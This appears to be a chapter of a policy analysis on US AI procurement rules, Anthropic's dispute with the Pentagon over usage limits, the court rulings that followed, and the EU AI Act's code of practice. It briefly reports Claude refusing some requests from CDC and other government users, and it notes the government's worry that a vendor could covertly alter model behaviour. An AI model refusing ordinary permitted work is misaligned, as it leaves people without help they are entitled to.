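The budget office published its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It tells agencies to request four things from every seller of an LLM: an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model; a summary document such as a model card, which typically describes the training, the risks found and the measures against them; user guides; and a way for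 users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, as a public chatbot might. The seller may then have to describe the training steps that affect factual accuracy, the kinds of output its safety filters block, the results of its own bias tests, any training it did abroad, and any changes it made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. He exempted national security systems from the guidance but encouraged agencies to apply it there too. The guidance lapses after two years unless his office decides otherwise.

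Careful developers already publish much of this paperwork, which makes up a good part of their safety branding. It also helps them sell under the "woke AI" order, but only a little, because Vought set no minimum level of detail and a thin model card may do as well as a thorough one.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many other agencies, spent much of 2026 turning the guidance into a standard clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft named DEI as an example of dogma and gave sellers no chance to correct a fault before they became liable for removal costs. In June the GSA removed the reference to DEI and added written notice and a chance to fix the problem. It also required sellers to "ensure" compliance, where previously they had only to make commercial efforts,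 according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with objections, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is much milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Sellers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. In return, the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Sellers must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or weakens the model's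 safety guardrails. The requirement to report weakened guardrails suggests that the government does not see safety as merely ideology.

Unlike the GSA, the Pentagon did not soften its language. On 20 October its contracting chief, John Tenaglia, reminded military buyers that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory and sent them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

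### How safety became a partisan word

The administration had begun to avoid the word "safety" before Trump signed the order. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He was applying a charge about what chatbots may say to the standards of a body that tested what models could do.

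According to the same statement, the renamed centre would still evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are much the same dangers that developers list in their safety frameworks. FedScoop judged that the body's main role was largely unchanged. Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming was deliberate and marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both readings are plausible, and a developer whose brand is built on the word "safety" has reason to care about the centre's name as well as its work.

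At the end of May 2026, the institute's parent agency went further and renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and a mandate to support safe and trustworthy AI. The National (2026) reports that the group will now focus on innovation and adoption.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the argument to usage limits in January 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that his AI strategy had a section on responsible AI titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The next sentence, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers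 to Efficient AI Development*, he dismissed "equitable AI" and promised not to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

These are different complaints. A model that misreports history because of its training is inaccurate, but a developer can refuse to let the military use even an accurate model for autonomous weapons. Hegseth presented both as obstacles that social ideology had created for the department. A month later, the government banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over this kind of restriction on military use.

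By September 2026 some of Trump's allies were treating worry about catastrophic risk as an ideology. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, describe a memo that was circulating in the White House that month, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money and has long supported work on AI risk. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it preferred foreigners to citizens, "shrimp over families", and possible machine minds to Americans. The adviser named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and called his family's connections "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also brought up the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, as well as abortion and veganism,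 without directly tying either of those two topics to Amodei.

The memo was one adviser's work, not government policy, so it is better evidence of how Trump's allies wanted to fight Anthropic than of what any agency would do. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slower AI development that month, but Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. A source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology" opposed to the president's America First agenda.

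This accusation seems to conflict with the charge of fear-mongering, since a company that invents dangers to win favourable laws does not believe what it says, but a cultist does. Sacks could reconcile the two by arguing that sincere believers also profit from their beliefs, as Yandle's theory allows. However, the ideology charge is in one way worse for Anthropic's moral capital. Evidence of sincerity is a reasonable defence against someone who suspects a marketing trick, but it is useless with an audience that already accepts the sincerity and objects to the belief.

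### Neutrality as a condition of sale

There is a separate case for the order. A public buyer may decide what it buys, and citizens of every party pay for the models that agencies use and may have to rely on the answers. If a benefits office used a chatbot that treated conservative opinions as errors, conservatives would have a fair grievance. Trump put the point crudely when he signed the order, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, Sacks said the aim was to make truthfulness a contractual standard that sellers would not sacrifice to ideological bias.

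Supporters are also right that developers put values into their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has trained into Claude since early 2024, including respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. OpenAI has published evidence of a slant in its own models. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Developers have to choose their models' traits, and a government that buys the models may reasonably ask what those traits are.

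The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Political scientists have not agreed on how to measure slant. Andrew Hall of Stanford warned that a neutral chatbot could reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant, and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that "There's no clean solution". Neutrality is even harder to apply in military work. A critic quoted by the R Street Institute asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

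The order could also affect speech outside government. The Center for Democracy and Technology noted that the Supreme Court does not allow the government to use its spending to control what contractors say beyond the scope of the contract. A developer that trains one model for all its customers might change everyone's answers to keep a federal sale. The risk is smaller if the developer can adjust a separate government version with its own system prompt, which the order's disclosure route makes fairly easy.

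The order also has its own slant. Whether unconscious bias affects decisions is partly a question of fact, so a truth-seeking model ought to report the evidence whichever way it points. But Trump's order lists merely incorporating the concept of unconscious bias among the faults of DEI. When Sacks explained to reporters which biases the government had in mind, he said "really DEI is the main one", and the order gives no example of a right-wing bias.

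Officials have had an obvious opportunity to show that they would apply the principles evenly. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, says her organization and other civil society groups warned the budget office about Grok, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. By March 2026 the administration had expanded Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Hickok is an advocate, and her examples do not show how often Grok produces such outputs. But they are at least as serious as a picture of a black Founding Father, and there is no sign that xAI faced any consequences for them.

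### The developers' answers

Anthropic answered the charge of wokeness quickly. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei said studies had not found the company's models to be uniquely biased. 404 Media summarized this as a promise that its AI was not woke. Three weeks later, the company published a test of what it calls political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) placed the announcement in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI".

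The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political positions, for example about Republican and Democratic health policies. Anthropic wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics and gave them to six models. A grading model compared the two answers in each pair. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it received a low score for even-handedness. The grader also checked how often the answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused to help.

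| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic described the top four as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker than it looks, because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this and said such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Grader bias therefore probably doesn't explain much of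 the result.

The test measures whether a model treats two sides alike, so it mainly assesses compliance with the order's neutrality principle. The order also requires truthfulness. When one party has the facts wrong, a model that gives both sides equal depth and evidence would score well but mislead the user.

OpenAI had published a test of its own in October, four days before Clark's essay. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI's older models scored at most 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The company estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses in ordinary use showed any political bias. That rate is low partly because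 most people are not asking about politics.

Both companies passed tests they had designed themselves, and Vought's guidance accepts a seller's own results. He gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a suitable method, and Anthropic had published that kind of test a month before. Hickok objects to this reliance on self-assessment and wants independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models. It also says that three outside organizations are helping with a broader review of how Anthropic's models handle free expression and political conversations, which is a step toward independent evaluation.

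The September memo attacks Anthropic's people and beliefs and has little to do with Claude's replies, so tests using prompt pairs cannot answer it. Anthropic has instead distanced itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said of the movement in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. Amanda Askell, who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". These denials may be accurate about membership, but they understate the connection. Curi and Caputo note that Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and the lead drafter of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defended its latest major revision on the Effective Altruism Forum. The denials are unlikely to persuade the memo's readers, and supporters of effective altruism could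 take them as a sign that the company is embarrassed by its ties to them.

### Contracts lost under the order

There is no public record of a supplier losing a contract under Executive Order 14319. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any. The ban on Anthropic's products came from the dispute over military use. The GSA's clause has been in force only since October, and it caps a seller's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. Some companies may have altered their models or decided not to bid, which a list of cancelled contracts would not show.

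The ideology charge has mostly been a constant burden for Anthropic, imposed by a hostile audience without any incident. The company has had to publish reassurances and disown old associations, and it has lost access. When some of its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

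## The charge that a supplier with limits is a security risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The designation bars a supplier's products from some or all defence work on security grounds, and the government had normally reserved it for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. It had explained its refusal in public, and officials had not found any sabotage in the model.

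### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest history of what followed is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of the two lawsuits over the designation. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

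Anthropic allowed its national security customers more than it allowed others. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Lin found that both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing them.

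In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth made the demand department policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

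Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Officials grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The operation was apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection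 to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

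Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, announced the designation, and forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

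The formal paperwork followed on 3 and 4 March. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* explains that two letters designated Anthropic under two different statutes. On the day they arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "I think we are very close here."

### Who decides what the military may do

The government's best argument begins with democracy. Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could forbid missions, a commander would have to know the ethical views of each company whose software the system used. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think-tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds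 to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses.

The government also worried that a model that refuses an order halfway through an operation could get soldiers killed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that officials phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which is hard to imagine during an attack. He could also point to a small precedent from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied or suspected malice.

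Michael's memorandum recommending the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. But the company cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers later relied on a better argument, that Anthropic could build its moral judgments into the next version without telling anyone. The military will certainly want new versions, and tests may miss a subtle change. But this is true of any AI developer. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so their remaining argument was that they did not trust Anthropic.

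Anthropic answered the democratic argument by saying that it had never claimed to decide what the military does. It was saying what its own product could safely do, which a manufacturer is well placed to know, and it was willing to stop supplying the military. A company that won't sell a tool for one purpose does not stop the government from using another tool for it, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors to choose from.

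This is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was partly that the law permits too much, and legislators normally settle that question in a democracy. But the government's argument only justifies finding another supplier. It does not justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's order literally required. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, so the dispute was largely over who had the right to decide.

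### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of the statutes. Judge Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco, took the other case.

On 26 March the judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure until the court can decide the case. Associated Press' *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Chambers (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that she neither required the military to buy from Anthropic nor prevented it from moving to other suppliers.

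Michael replied within hours that the designation was still in full force under the second statute, which he said was outside her jurisdiction. Lawyers disagreed about whether he was right. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. In the meantime, it was reportedly letting employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

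Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win if it proved that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

She thought the officials' own words made the motive plain. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". For two years the military had accepted the same usage limits and praised the product. Officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after newspapers had reported the dispute, and they punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal.

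The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin replied that the government now said it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have prevented the punishment. This reasoning is doubtful, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare the company if it signed. Her point about the scale of the punishment is stronger. Officials who only wanted a compliant supplier had no need to ban Claude from agencies unrelated to defence.

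Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing before acting. She found that the designation did not fit the statute, a 2010 law on the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a military system. Congress had been thinking of hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to forbid contractors' other dealings with the company. Lin struck down the federal ban, the order to contractors and the designation under this statute. Anthropic lost on a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

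### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having a court manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then fighting Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

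On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined him. Trump appointed both, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

The second statute, from 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. It covers the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the decision depended heavily on how the majority read "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires bad intentions. Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates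 the product by training Claude to behave in certain ways, and denies some of its functions by withholding certain uses.

Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the military could not keep using an old model for ever, and that Anthropic would shape each new one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

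This reasoning weakens the case for reputational insurance, which depends on persuading an audience that a firm meant well. Katsas granted that Anthropic meant well but ruled against it because its motives did not matter under the 2018 law.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2010 defence procurement law | 2018 supply chain security law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
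| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Had to come before the designation | Could come after it |
| Result | Designation, federal ban and order to contractors struck down | Designation stands |

Most of these differences come from the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts disagree, however, about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it would not accept an essential term, not because of that advocacy.

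Both findings have some support. Hegseth's deadline was about the contract term, and he set it two days before Amodei's public refusal. That supports the D.C. Circuit, which was considering only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The insults and the much wider bans, all of which were part of Lin's case, are easier to explain as punishment for speaking out. The difference matters to other developers. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic was penalized for its usage limits and would have been even if it had kept quiet, whereas if Lin is right, it was penalized for defending them in public.

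Henderson's dissent focused on the word "manipulate". Because it is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces a restriction the Pentagon dislikes would certainly count as a risk. The company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. A software maker whose program limits the number of users might also qualify, if the Pentagon found the limit unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

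The majority's definition has one advantage in that it covers software that stops working, which does the same damage whatever its maker's motive. But Congress could have covered that danger without putting honest suppliers in the same category as saboteurs.

In practice, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems, but the rest of the government may use it. The D.C. Circuit did not revive the ban on civilian agencies or Hegseth's order about contractors' other business. Neither court decided whether the two usage limits are wise or whether Claude is fit for the uses they exclude, and Lin did not say that the military must accept such terms.

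On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

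### Cooperation and export controls

Meanwhile, Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government were fairly good. After briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced on 7 April that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House about working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

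Lin saw this as proof that nobody really feared sabotage. That may be right, but the departments defending computer networks may have wanted Mythos more than they worried about the Pentagon's complaint.

The thaw ended on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 1 July, after the company had added safeguards. The expert in the title thought Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype", but the Commerce Department evidently disagreed.

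Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) compares the controls with an executive order from the same month. Trump had asked for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and his order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw models. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. By the time Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI" in August, the administration he had served already had something like one, with no published rules.

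Anthropic's own warnings could plausibly have given the government its grounds. The company had told officials about Mythos before making it available outside the company, and a developer that says its model needs special handling invites the government to treat it differently. The Commerce Department's apparent interest in safeguards also resembles Anthropic's concerns.

However, OpenAI markets itself much less on warnings, and the government held back its model too. Officials probably worried about what the strongest models could do, regardless of who made them or what the makers said. The government treated Anthropic more harshly, giving it a legal order but OpenAI a request. Anthropic's warnings, its bad relations with the administration, or a real difference between the models could explain this, but two cases are too few to tell. The Information reported in early November that the administration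 was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot check the reasons.

In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei had said that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the government's lawyers argued in court that AI was too opaque for the military to trust Anthropic. Katsas made a similar point at the hearing in May when he called the model "still unpredictable". A developer that talks openly about the faults of AI does give its opponents an argument. But the government's lawyers conceded that rivals' models have the same faults, and the Pentagon kept buying those models. Anthropic's refusal and public criticism can therefore explain why the Pentagon singled it out, but its warnings about the technology cannot.

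Anthropic's relations with parts of the government improved again after the summer. In early September the commerce secretary said the company had settled its differences with the government, but the Pentagon responded that it still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site that published 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*.

### What the dispute has cost

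The bans took effect quickly. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. Within about a week the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and others had stopped using it or begun to do so. A nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse, and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor.

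One business partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year to Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in defence. Defence contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to the company with concerns.

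Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It put the loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to make these forecasts large, and Lin's injunction soon suspended most of the measures. By September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The company has not published a breakdown that would let anyone check this.

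The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $65 billion by August. A loss of $3 billion would be closer to 5%. The government cited the company's growth as evidence that the label had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after she had blocked the measures, and nobody knows how much faster Anthropic might have grown without the dispute.

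Other suppliers bore some of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that contracts had been terminated, partnerships had been frozen, and members had had to re-engineer products containing work done with Claude. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued in the D.C. Circuit that the designation imposed heavy compliance burdens on companies that were not involved in the dispute. Such companies have a reason to avoid the next supplier that argues with the Pentagon, even if they agree with that supplier.

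Anthropic also gained supporters it might not have had otherwise. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs supporting it from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Their goodwill may be worth something, but they don't decide which AI the Pentagon buys.

All these losses arose without any incident, so they are an ongoing drawback of safety branding. The closest things to an incident were some refused requests at a health agency and one executive's question about a military raid. Lin wrote that the government had identified no reason to believe Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with a military operation or planned to.

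## How European regulators credit safety commitments

By the time the Pentagon punished Anthropic over its usage limits, the European Union had already made other safety practices that developers advertise a legal requirement. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must take commitments under the code into account when it fines a company. The Act thus requires regulators to give some of the consideration that a firm in Godfrey's theory can only hope to earn through goodwill.

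### Duties, powers and fines

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is in this group, the same threshold Anthropic chose for its June 2026 proposal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

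Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect each model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has only had the powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or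 recall it.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which is close to the guilty mind that Godfrey borrowed from criminal law. It can also fine a developer for supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request to restrict one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

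Anthropic's leaked bill would have required the US government to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can act first, and the court reviews its fines afterwards. But developers do not need a licence before they release a model, so the Act is not the "DMV for AI" that Sacks warned about.

### What the code asks for

Article 55 leaves much undefined, including what counts as an adequate evaluation. The code, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a third on safety and security for those with systemic risk. The third chapter contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

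The first is to adopt a safety framework. For each of the main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier will need and estimate when its model will reach the next one. It must review the framework at least once a year, explain any changes, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Much of this resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

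Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The weapons and cyber risks are nearly the same ones that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called "demonstrable" when he removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name.

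Signatories also promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, assess it again, and restrict it or keep it off the market as necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, but it had signed the code the previous summer and so remains committed to something similar. The commitment is weaker than it sounds because each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them to a regulator.

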